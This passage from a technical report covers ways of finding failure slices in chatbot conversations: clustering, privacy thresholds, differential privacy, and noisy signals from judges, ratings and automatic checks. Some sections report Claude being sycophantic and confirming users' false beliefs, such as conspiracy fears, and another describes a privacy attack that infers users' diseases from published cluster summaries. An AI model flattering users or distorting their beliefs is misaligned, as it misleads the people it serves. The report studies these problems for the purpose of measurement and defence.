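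Many faults would probably spread across topics. For example, a faulty server or a bug in handling long messages affects people whatever they are asking about.

Without the flag, the operator could miss even the fault confined to two topics, because the titles of those clusters would look normal. Another facet, such as the number of messages per conversation, might reveal it. If affected users each send two extra messages to get a proper answer, the average in the two clusters rises by two. The same extra messages spread over all the topics would raise each cluster's average by only 0.004.

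Real clusters can also be much larger than 100 conversations. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, one of the studies from the pilot, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) received 185 clusters of user requests from 249,834 conversations, an average of about 1,350 per cluster. If a cluster of that size contained a topic of 100 conversations and every reply in that topic failed, the cluster's failure rate would rise only from 5% to 12%.

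### Choosing another facet

The question the model answers about each conversation determines which conversations end up together. If the question is about the topic, the 200 faulty conversations may be scattered across the map. If it is about how the reply went wrong, the model might write something like "the reply left out the last rows of the table" for many of them, and k-means would group those together.

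Screening out the good replies first makes sense. If a model catches 60% of bad replies and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, it would flag about 7,900 of the 100,000 conversations, including 120 of the 200 faulty ones. Those 120 would form their own cluster if their descriptions were similar enough.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, at 2024 prices and with conversations of about 750 words. Reading the conversations and writing one summary of each accounts for $45 of this, so asking a second question about each conversation would cost roughly another $45.

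The clustering may still go wrong. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) reports that standard clustering methods grouped descriptions of errors in ways that agreed poorly with groups made by people. A language model that built the groups step by step worked better.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) used this approach on 700 failed attempts by teams of language models. A model described what had gone wrong in each attempt, without a list of failure types to choose from, and k-means grouped the descriptions into sixteen themes. The researchers already knew that all 700 attempts had failed, whereas a chatbot operator would first have to find the failures.

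Shao and colleagues had a model check real conversations with Claude for "friction", which included misunderstandings, wrong outputs and failed attempts to reach the user's goal. It found friction in 49.7% of conversations, but this includes cases where Claude asked the user to clarify a vague request, so it is not a failure rate. For each conversation with friction, the model described what went wrong, the cause and how the user responded, and judged whether the friction was productive. It traced 38.6% of the cases to Claude, 19.4% to the user and 42.0% to both.

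One result looks like an error slice. When users reworded a request after an image was removed, the friction was unproductive 40.4% of the time, about twice the rate for ordinary rewording. An engineer could investigate that group, although the rate depends on what the model judged to be unproductive.

Rare faults can go unnoticed even with a facet about failures. The descriptions of what went wrong formed 97 clusters of about 1,280 conversations each. A fault in 0.2% of the sample would affect 500 conversations, so it could easily end up in a larger cluster with a title such as "Incorrect or outdated information".

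The accuracy of such answers is also hard to check. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten public WildChat conversations, where the model at first agreed with people only 56% of the time. They rewrote the questions until it agreed with people on all the sampled conversations, but perfect agreement on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. They could not check the answers against the Claude conversations, which Anthropic keeps private. Anthropic found that some questions from the pilot worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on its own traffic.

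According to Anthropic's appendix, Claude will find something to criticise, however small, in every conversation if the question it is given assumes a problem. Cluster names can then exaggerate these criticisms, for example by calling ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". The appendix recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", and using fixed categories to measure how common a problem is.

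Anthropic followed that second approach in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), its clearest published use of the tool to address a quality failure. It selected about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal advice and used a classifier to detect sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. Sycophancy appeared in 9% of all these conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic created training examples from these findings, and in a later test Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic notes that other changes to the model could also explain the improvement.

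That study found error slices, but Anthropic chose both the failure and the nine subject areas in advance. An earlier effort to reduce needless refusals also started from a known problem. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic employee who said the company looked at the topics Clio identified and commissioned new training data on them.

Other developers have built similar systems, mostly to study usage. *Urania* (2025) presents a Google system that summarises what people ask chatbots, with a formal privacy guarantee. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) describe another Google system, for AI features that run on people's own devices. They mention that it could also be used to find failures.

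*Discover patterns in production traces with the Insights Agent* describes a tool from LangChain, which sells monitoring software for AI applications. The tool lets customers cluster conversations by how people use a product or by "poor interactions", which it detects from signs that a conversation went badly. LangChain argues that clustering is needed because nobody can write an automatic check for a pattern they haven't discovered yet.

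That is true of the specific pattern, but someone still has to choose the facet, and a broad facet captures only the problems the model detects. A user who doesn't realise that a table is missing its last rows won't complain, and a small model summarising the conversation may not count the rows. The model could reasonably answer "nothing" if asked what went wrong. It would be more likely to find the fault if asked whether the reply included every row, but an operator would probably ask that only after starting to suspect the fault.

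## What privacy rules remove from view

Clio removes information at four stages to protect users. A fault could therefore be missing from its results even if an operator asks the right question about every conversation, such as whether the reply included all the rows of a table, and the model answers correctly each time. Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

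### What each layer removes

The protection starts when a model summarizes each conversation. The model has to leave out identifying details, and *Urania* quotes an instruction that also rules out proper nouns. But a proper noun is sometimes the best clue to an error. If a chatbot garbles files exported from one small company's accounting program, the summaries may mention accounting files but not the program.

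Other details disappear less predictably. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on 100 artificial medical conversations. With Claude models, 49% of the summaries still included the user's disease, which the researchers count as a privacy failure. But an engineer tracing a fault that affects questions about one disease would lose about half the evidence in this first step.

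Clio then discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. This layer removes the most evidence of small faults.

When a model names the remaining clusters, it must again leave out private information. Each cluster keeps its size and any failure rate, but its title may omit a clue that remained in dozens of summaries.

Finally, another model scores each title and description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any cluster that scores below 3, however large. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that privacy limits how much detail they can see, and that they may miss clusters about some public figures or organisations. If a chatbot started giving wrong facts about one politician, Clio could remove thousands of those conversations at this stage. Clio, as they describe it, also doesn't support analysis by geography, which would make a regional fault harder to spot.

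These layers do protect people. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, no cluster with private information got through all four.

For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the thresholds and the audit and lets staff trace results back to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised people may see the results. Runs of this kind uncovered the spam network and the accounts reselling access to Claude described in the previous section. Because two of Clio's four protections were off, these findings are weaker evidence of what an analyst would find with all four on.

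### Twenty conversations in a sample of 100,000

Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and a fault spoils 0.02% of them, or 2,000, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 20. Even if the clustering put all 20 in a cluster of their own, Clio would discard that cluster because it is smaller than the minimum.

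Worse clustering could keep them in view. If the same cluster also included 80 ordinary conversations, it would pass the threshold. With the usual 5% failure rate among those 80, the cluster's overall failure rate would be 24%.

A larger sample can also bring a fault that affects many people above the threshold. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain 50 faulty ones on average, so the cluster would pass only about half the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the operator needs about 310,000 conversations, which would cost about $150 at Tamkin and colleagues' estimate of $48.81 per 100,000. A run on all ten million would cost about $4,900.

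The minimum number of accounts is harder to get around. Suppose it is also 50, and two faults each spoil 2,000 conversations. The first affects 2,000 people once each, so it meets the minimum. The second affects 40 small firms, each using one account 50 times a day to process the same kind of form, so it stays hidden.

| Sample size | Faulty conversations | Accounts, if 2,000 people are affected | Accounts, if 40 firms are affected |
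|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 250,000 | 50 | 50 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 40 |

The 40 firms never reach the minimum, even if the operator processes every conversation. More days of data help only if new firms encounter the fault.

Lowering the minimum to 5 would make faults that affect as little as 0.005% of traffic visible in a sample of 100,000 conversations. Raising it to 500 would hide any fault that affects less than 0.5% of traffic, which is 50,000 conversations a day on this service.

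### Adding noise to a count

A minimum group size doesn't stop someone from combining the published results with other knowledge. Suppose an operator publishes that 51 conversations were about a rare illness. One user then deletes a conversation, and the operator's next published count is 50. Anyone who knows about the deletion can work out that the user's conversation was about the illness.

Differential privacy prevents this kind of inference by adding randomness to the results. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, and let $M$ be the procedure that produces the published result. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible results,

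$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. Adding one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.11 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$, and 22,000 when $\varepsilon = 10$. The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, often one in a million.

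To protect a count, the operator adds a random whole number $x$, drawn with probability

$$\Pr[x] = \frac{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{-\varepsilon}}\; e^{-\varepsilon |x|}$$

The most likely noise value is zero, and each step away from zero is less likely by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A published count of 52 could be a true count of 51 plus noise of 1, or a true count of 50 plus noise of 2. Noise of 1 is more likely than noise of 2 by exactly the permitted factor, $e^{\varepsilon}$, so when $\varepsilon$ is small the reader learns very little about which count is true.

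The noise is the same size for large and small groups. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it changes a count by at most 30 about 95% of the time. That is at most 1.5% of a count of 2,000, but a count of 20 could come out as 50 or as less than zero. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise almost always changes a count by at most 3, so the operator could still see that the smaller count was about 20.

However, privacy loss adds up when an analyst asks several questions about the same conversations, and someone looking for an unanticipated failure has to ask many. Counts for separate clusters can each use the full $\varepsilon$, since each conversation belongs to only one cluster. But if an analyst asks 20 questions about every conversation and the total $\varepsilon$ is 1, each question gets 0.05 and the noise can reach about 60.

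Noise can't hide the name of a category, and a name such as "appeals against the closure of a village school" may be revealing by itself. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, therefore publish a category found in the data only if its noisy count exceeds

$$\tau = 1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 10$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, the threshold is about 48.5. A category of 20 conversations would have roughly a 0.2% chance of passing. So the formal method can end up with much the same cut-off as the rule of thumb.

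### What Urania and its successors lose

Google's Urania applies these ideas to a pipeline like Clio's. It finds the cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that look too small. A model then reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a prepared list, usually of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's title from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations.

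A cluster's title can hardly describe a fault that the keywords don't cover. If no keyword refers to missing rows, a cluster full of cut-off tables will probably get a title about spreadsheets.

The researchers compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the simplified version's topics Urania recovered:

| Protection | $\varepsilon$ for clustering | $\varepsilon$ for keywords | Topics recovered |
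|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, it fell by only 11% while topic coverage fell by 36%. *Urania* suggests that the private clustering may systematically leave out certain kinds of conversation, but the tests couldn't identify which ones. Even the strongest setting is fairly loose, with a total $\varepsilon$ of 5 (including the cluster sizes and the keyword list), which means one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of 148.

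A language model judge nevertheless preferred the private summaries to the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This result is weak evidence about how much detail was lost, because the judge compared two summaries of the same conversation and did not have to consider which topics were missing. When scored separately, both kinds of summary averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Google researchers have since tried two other designs. One, *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), does not use embeddings. A model summarises each document and lists keywords. The system keeps the keywords whose noisy counts are high enough, and a model proposes topics based on them. The system then assigns the documents to topics and repeats the process within each topic. The researchers found that Urania's quality drops sharply under strong privacy protection, whereas CALLIOPE is designed to produce broader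 topics. They tested it on short texts such as bank queries, film reviews and news articles, so it may do less well on long conversations.

If no keywords remain after noise is added, CALLIOPE's model generates topics from its training. These topics may still be sensible, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but someone could have guessed them without looking at the data, so an analyst could not use them to find an unanticipated failure.

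SHIP starts from a list of the analyst's questions. It identifies the attributes they require, builds categories for each attribute, and releases an artificial table whose rows follow the patterns in the real data. On artificial conversations at $\varepsilon = 1$, reports based on Urania's output contained 17.7% of the findings they should have. Reports based on SHIP's output contained 84% to 89% on WildChat, across all privacy settings. The comparison may favour SHIP because Urania wasn't built to answer specific questions. SHIP also organises its categories into three levels, as the reference answers do, which may give it a further advantage.

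If one column of the table recorded whether the reply failed, an analyst could run SliceLine on it to find slices without any further loss of privacy, because the table is already safe to release. But the artificial rows preserve relationships only among small sets of attributes, so they might not reproduce a failure that depends on several conditions at once. Someone also has to think of the failure column beforehand, and Chen and colleagues leave discovering unanticipated patterns to future work.

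Urania and CALLIOPE guarantee privacy for each conversation rather than for each user. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that a user with many conversations can affect both the clustering and the statistics of several clusters. With $\varepsilon = 1$ per conversation, the guarantee for someone with ten conversations weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$. Protecting all ten together at the original level would take about ten times as much noise, which would hide more small groups.

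### How well the rules protect people

Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy layers like Clio's aren't enough. In their attack, an outsider who knows a few facts about a person tries to learn which disease that person discussed with the chatbot. The outsider can add conversations to the data and read the published summaries. The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of the system, not Anthropic's live one, using a mix of artificial medical conversations and real conversations from WildChat.

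In tests with 1,000 conversations, the attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. The attack gave a confident answer for 65% of targets when the copy ran on Qwen models and 17% when it ran on Claude models. Every answer in the Claude runs was correct. In a test with 100,000 conversations, the attack gave a confident answer for 2% of targets with Claude, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. These runs left out Clio's final audit, but separate tests showed that such audits can miss serious leaks.

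The often-quoted 65% therefore comes from a small sample and from models that Anthropic doesn't use. Even 2% is a real privacy breach for the people affected, because the attacker can tell which answers to trust.

According to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Anthropic opened the system to some outside researchers in August 2026 and reported then that independent testers hadn't managed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers didn't consider an attacker who knows an outside researcher's plans and adds conversations tailored to those plans. One of the colleagues, Kairouz, also co-wrote *Urania*, which takes the rival approach, but the objection doesn't depend on that. Better filtering would also remove more details that help explain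 a fault.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) studied a simpler threat, a person who only reads the published summaries. Mehta planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then clustered the conversations. When the summaries quoted the conversations, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. With a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and a filter that removed such strings, no planted strings leaked.

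The high leak rate comes from quoting, which Clio's instructions are meant to prevent. The minimum cluster size reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%, although the discarded clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings and probably a similar share of the conversations. The rule therefore hid much of the variety in the traffic. It may not have been necessary, because the filter was designed to recognise strings like the planted ones, but Mehta didn't test the filter alone.

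### Keeping some of the evidence

Stronger privacy protection hides small groups, and unanticipated faults are often confined to such groups, since a fault that affects everyone tends to show up in general measures. People in small groups are also the easiest to identify. Forty firms that share an unusual form, or a few dozen speakers of a rare language, therefore need the most protection but are the least likely to have their problem noticed. No single minimum group size can both protect these people and reveal the faults that affect them, but an operator can change what data it collects, who sees it and when it counts the failures.

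A service could ask users who report a bad reply whether staff may read the conversation. Suppose users of the service above press "dislike" in 1.6% of the faulty conversations, ten times the usual rate that Hong and colleagues found, and half of them agree to share. Staff would then receive about 16 faulty conversations a day, including the name of the accounting program. Someone would still have to sort these from roughly 8,000 others, but no threshold would apply. Faults that users don't notice would still go unreported.

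Restricted review could use the existing arrangements for safety work, which let authorised staff open example conversations from a cluster. This would reveal the 40 firms, but it would also expose people who had broken no rules, and they would have to trust the operator to limit who reads their conversations. The controls that make such access acceptable also take time, and Anthropic has said that its own controls slowed an investigation of faulty replies in 2025.

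The operator can also measure failures before removing any data. A model reads each full conversation, marks the reply as good or bad, and passes on only the mark. Suppose Clio is about to discard the cluster of 20 faulty conversations, which belongs to a broader category of 1,000. Counting failures before the discard gives the category a failure rate of 6.9%, compared with about 5% afterward. Noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could easily hide this small difference, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ the difference would remain detectable.

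Tamkin and colleagues did something similar to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. A model scored how concerning each conversation was, and the team compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the team found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job application help and Dungeons & Dragons characters' combat statistics, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The team found these error slices by comparing cluster averages, although safety runs don't apply the thresholds.

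Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, show that the approach can work with formal privacy protection. They used Urania, with a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04, to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and the researchers published only averages and left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

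One question was whether the user had discarded an image and asked again in nearly the same words, which may be a sign of dissatisfaction. Among countries with more than 100 such conversations, Cambodia had the highest rate, at 21.2%. An engineer might want to know whether the system handles Khmer, Cambodia's main language, badly. But the privacy rules also kept the researchers from checking the model's answers to the question against the conversations, so the high rate could be partly due to the model misreading Khmer.

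## Substitutes for the missing error label

The high rate in Cambodia could come from the image system or from the model that read the conversations, and every substitute for an error label raises the same doubt. An operator can have a judge model grade replies, count users' ratings, look for complaints in the next message, run automatic checks, compare two versions of the chatbot, or pay people to grade a sample. All of these methods make mistakes. Mistakes concentrated in one group can create a false slice, as in the example of Finnish replies, or hide a real one.

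### How an imperfect signal distorts slices

Suppose a signal flags a share $t$ of bad replies and a share $f$ of good ones. In a group where a share $r$ of the replies are bad, it flags

$$p = t\,r + f\,(1-r) = f + (t-f)\,r$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same in two groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes the stray $f$:

$$p_1 - p_2 = (t-f)(r_1 - r_2)$$

The gap between the groups shrinks but keeps its direction as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so $t$ is 0.7 and $f$ is 0.1. The first two rows of the table use those values.

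| Group | Truly bad | $t$ | $f$ | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 2% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 11.2% |
| Error slice | 10% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 16% |
| Healthy group that the signal misjudges | 2% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 21% |
| Error slice that the signal can't detect | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |

A true gap of 8 percentage points appears as 4.8, but more data can make up for this. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an operator would need about 130 correctly graded replies from each group, or about 800 from each group graded with this signal. The signal is easy to collect, so getting 800 is practical. A search such as SliceLine can use the flags directly because it accepts any non-negative error score.

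In the third row, the healthy group outranks the real slice, and a larger sample only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Any false-flag rate above about 15% is enough to cause this, so the rate doesn't have to double. In the last row, the signal flags good and bad replies equally often, so a group that fails five times as often as ordinary traffic looks slightly better than ordinary traffic.

There is a standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives by solving the first equation for the true rate:

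$$r = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

This correction turns the slice's 16% back into 10%. But applying the general values of $t$ and $f$ to the misjudged group turns its 21% into 18.3%, which is even further above the real slice. Getting the correct 2% requires that group's own false-flag rate, which no one will have measured unless they had already thought of the group.

### Judge models

A judge model grades how well a reply meets the standard in the judge's instructions. It is the most general of the substitutes because it can grade any reply on any topic. It misses failures that its instructions don't cover or that it can't recognise. A judge that makes the same error as GPT-5 would approve the answer that Montreal is north of London. A judge given only the text can't determine whether a spreadsheet formula worked when the user tried it.

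Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $t - f$ directly, under its statistical name, Youden's J. A value of 1 means a perfect judge and 0 means the judge's verdicts carry no information. Two judges graded answers from two small models on exam questions with known answers:

| Subject and judge | $t - f$ on Gemma 3's answers | $t - f$ on Qwen 2.5's answers |
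|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

At 0.09, a true gap of 8 percentage points would appear as less than one point. Stronger judges would probably score higher throughout. For slices, it matters more how much the same judge's performance varied with the subject and with the model that wrote the answers. A chatbot's traffic covers far more than two subjects, so a map of judge scores by topic partly shows how accurate the judge is on each topic.

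Language has a similar effect. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges were significantly better at comparing answers in European languages than in African ones, and that the gap was larger for subjects tied to culture. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested judges on the easier task of telling whether a model had complied with or refused a request. The judges typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but agreement on Igbo was lower and less consistent.

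*JuICE* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that judges often give middling scores in lower-resource languages, which have little text to train on. Suppose a judge gives nearly every Igbo reply 3 out of 5. Igbo's apparent failure rate then depends on the operator's cut-off, not on the quality of the replies. Igbo appears to have almost no failures if the operator counts only scores of 2 or less, but it appears to be the worst group on the service if the operator also counts scores of 3.

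*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether researchers tested the judge in every language they used it on. An operator can test the judge in each language because it can list the languages, but it can't test the judge on groups it hasn't discovered.

Overall agreement figures can also overstate how closely a model's ratings match people's. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of 1.5 million conversations for cases in which Claude might undermine users' judgment. A model rated each kind of problem as none, mild, moderate or severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. But a model that always answered "mild" would also be within one level for every conversation that people hadn't rated severe.

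### Ratings and reactions

Users know things that a judge doesn't, such as whether the formula worked or whether the letter sounded like them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues this in its title. But a thumbs-down only records that a user was unhappy enough to press a button. Very few users do this, as the rates in the introduction showed, and the signal misses failures that please the user.

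*Who's in Charge?* has the clearest evidence of that. Its researchers classified more than 500,000 user-rated conversations and looked at those in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief that strangers were conspiring against them. Users gave these conversations a larger share of thumbs up than conversations in general. The same was true when users showed signs of having adopted the false belief. Ratings were well below average only for cases involving values and actions, where users often expressed regret.

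For this kind of failure, $t$ is smaller than $f$, so the gap reverses and the slice looks like one of the chatbot's strengths. The people who rate conversations are also self-selected, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so the size of the effect on ordinary traffic is uncertain.

Two signals from users can also agree without showing that the model's answers are better. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which National Review quotes, reports that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than others, both with a classifier that estimates satisfaction and in direct feedback. ChatGPT may handle these requests better, but people who ask for information often can't tell when an answer is wrong, and that would also raise both scores.

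Since ratings are rare, researchers also look at what the user types next. Someone who rephrases a request, corrects the chatbot or gives up may be reacting to a bad reply. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how well software can detect such reactions. Unusually, the users themselves had marked which ChatGPT replies dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages in 107 conversations, 17.8% followed such a reply.

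The software ranked messages from most to least likely to follow a bad reply. The researchers scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of correct picks moving down the list. A random order scores 17.8%. The best method scored 33.2%, and GPT-5.1 scored 26.1% when given only the user's message and two worked examples.

Showing GPT-5.1 the chatbot's reply as well reduced its score to about 20%. Saito and colleagues suggest that it mistook changes of subject for dissatisfaction. In one case, the chatbot had explained how to build a search function and the user replied with a single line of code. The user was satisfied, but the model classified the message as a complaint. If this happens often, messages from programmers who paste code without explanation would look like an error slice.

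The user's previous message was more helpful to some methods. One method looks for messages whose embeddings are unusually far from their neighbours, and its score rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it used the previous message as well as the current one. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop and then typed only "SHORTER". That word is hard to interpret alone, but the abrupt change from a full request is a clue that the reply was bad. No method came close to detecting bad replies reliably, and small differences between methods mean little because each test set had only about 250 messages, of which about 44 followed a bad reply.

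Rules for interpreting the user's next message can also distort slices. For Google's internal coding assistant, Nam and colleagues labelled a message "unsatisfied" if it criticised the previous reply or reported a new error that the reply had directly caused. They labelled an error message pasted without comment "cannot judge". This is a careful rule for measuring sentiment, but it can miss repeated crashes, because developers are likely to report them by pasting only the error message.

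*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), by contrast, counts a repeated request as negative feedback even if the user has edited it slightly. In its example, a user asks for an email apologising for missing a meeting because of traffic, then asks for the same email with a car accident as the reason. The first email may have been bad, or the user may have changed the excuse. If a shop owner used one template to request hundreds of product descriptions, this rule would seem to count the repeated requests as negative feedback even if the owner was satisfied with the results.

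Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to improve a model by using the content of users' feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Abandonment is the hardest reaction to interpret. A user who leaves after one reply may have got the answer they needed or lost patience, and the log looks the same in both cases. A user who discovers a week later that the advice was wrong may never report it.

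### Automatic checks

A program can check whether a reply is in the user's language, whether code runs, or whether the reply stopped at the length limit. Each check measures only one property, though usually very accurately. Code that runs can still give the wrong result, and a reply in the right language can still be nonsense.

This makes automatic checks very good for some faults and useless for others. Suppose an update makes the chatbot answer in the wrong language half the time for 1% of its users, and a language check wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand. The check would flag about 50% of replies in that group and 0.1% elsewhere, a contrast that no judge in Fiedler's tests could match. If the update had instead made the chatbot drop rows from tables, the check would flag 0.1% of replies both inside and outside the group.

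False flags tend to concentrate in particular tasks. A user who writes in English and asks for a Thai translation should get a reply in Thai, so a simple check that the reply matches the user's language would flag nearly all successful translations. A check for code that doesn't run would flag correct replies to teachers who ask for broken code as an exercise. These false slices are easy to recognise from a few examples, and the operator can then add an exception to the rule.

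Someone has to think of a failure before writing a check for it, but the group where it occurs can still be a surprise. An operator who checks the language of every reply may unexpectedly find that the failures all come from one version of the phone app. Automatic checks therefore suit the first situation described in the introduction, where the operator knows the error and needs to find the group.

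### Disagreement between two versions

After an update, the operator can send the same requests to the old and new versions and look for groups of requests whose replies differ most. This requires no definition of a good reply, so it can pick up changes that nobody expected. However, it measures change rather than quality, so it misses faults that both versions share and can't tell an improvement from a regression.

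Replies also differ when nothing has changed. In the introduction's example, GPT-4 Turbo refused the same request for a cartoon synopsis nine times out of ten. If that is its true refusal rate, two runs of the same version would disagree 18% of the time, because

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

The operator should therefore run the old version twice and subtract the rate at which those two runs differ from the rate at which the old and new versions differ. If the chance of failure on every request in a group rises from 5% to 50%, one version succeeds and the other fails on half of the requests, compared with 9.5% for two runs of the old version. The excess is about 40 percentage points, and it is zero for an unaffected group. With free text, software must first identify which differences in wording matter, and a longer greeting on every reply could hide more important changes.

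Replaying requests also misses faults outside the model. If one misconfigured server garbles replies, a test that runs on other servers will show no change.

To learn whether the new replies are better or worse, the operator again needs a judge, and comparing two models is harder for a judge than grading one. In Fiedler's maths test, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put one model 4.6 percentage points behind the other when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. In biology, the standard correction, which used one set of error rates for both models, gave a high-confidence result in the wrong direction. The judge's accuracy varied with the model it was grading, as it might after an update that changes a chatbot's style.

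*Fairness or Fluency?* also examines whether judges favour major languages when comparing two answers in different languages. If they do, an update that makes a chatbot answer Thai questions in English could look like an improvement.

### A working case at Anthropic

The comparison of safety classifiers in the previous section is slice discovery without true labels. The classifiers under test flagged harmful conversations, and Clio's clusters were the candidate slices. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, which served as a substitute for the true label. Tamkin and colleagues looked for clusters in which the average score and the share of flagged conversations diverged.

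The correlation of 0.71 across clusters means that each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The clusters where the two measures disagreed were more useful than their overall agreement. Besides résumé advice and Dungeons & Dragons statistics, the wrongly flagged clusters included security-related programming questions and requests for help choosing a profile picture. The classifiers may have flagged the résumé cluster because résumés contain personal details, which also appear in attempts to track or target people.

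The classifiers missed other content besides translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

The method found groups that were hard to anticipate, such as Dungeons & Dragons, without anyone having to suspect them beforehand. It had two advantages over a search for bad chatbot replies. The classifiers gave a yes or no, and the judge only had to decide whether a conversation was harmful. A judge of chatbot replies needs different standards for a poem, a tax question and a table.

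Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth. They had checked it against people's ratings of 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84. Anthropic's safety tools had flagged half of those conversations, and mixing clearly harmful conversations with mostly ordinary ones makes a high correlation easier to reach. The check also doesn't show that the score is equally accurate in every cluster. A reader can easily confirm that combat statistics are harmless, but if the judge and the classifiers both miss some kind of harm, the two measures agree and the cluster doesn't stand out.

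### Carrying labels over to unlabelled data

Another approach is to learn slices from labelled examples and then look for new members among unlabelled ones. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) does this for text classifiers with a method named Edisa. Like Domino, Edisa fits a mixture model, but it replaces the true label with an "error distance", the difference between the true label $y$ and the classifier's predicted probabilities $\hat{y}$.

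Suppose a classifier gives a comment an 80% chance of being toxic. If the comment is toxic, the distance for the toxic class is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If it isn't, the distance is $0 - 0.8 = -0.8$. A slice of harmless comments that the classifier mistakes for toxic would have distances near −0.8.

For an unlabelled comment with embedding $z$, the true label is missing, so Edisa tries every possible label and adds up the results. It assigns the comment to the slice $S_j$ with the highest value of

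$$P(S_j)\,P(z \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)^{\lambda_{\hat{y}}} \sum_{y} P(y - \hat{y} \mid S_j)^{\lambda_E}$$

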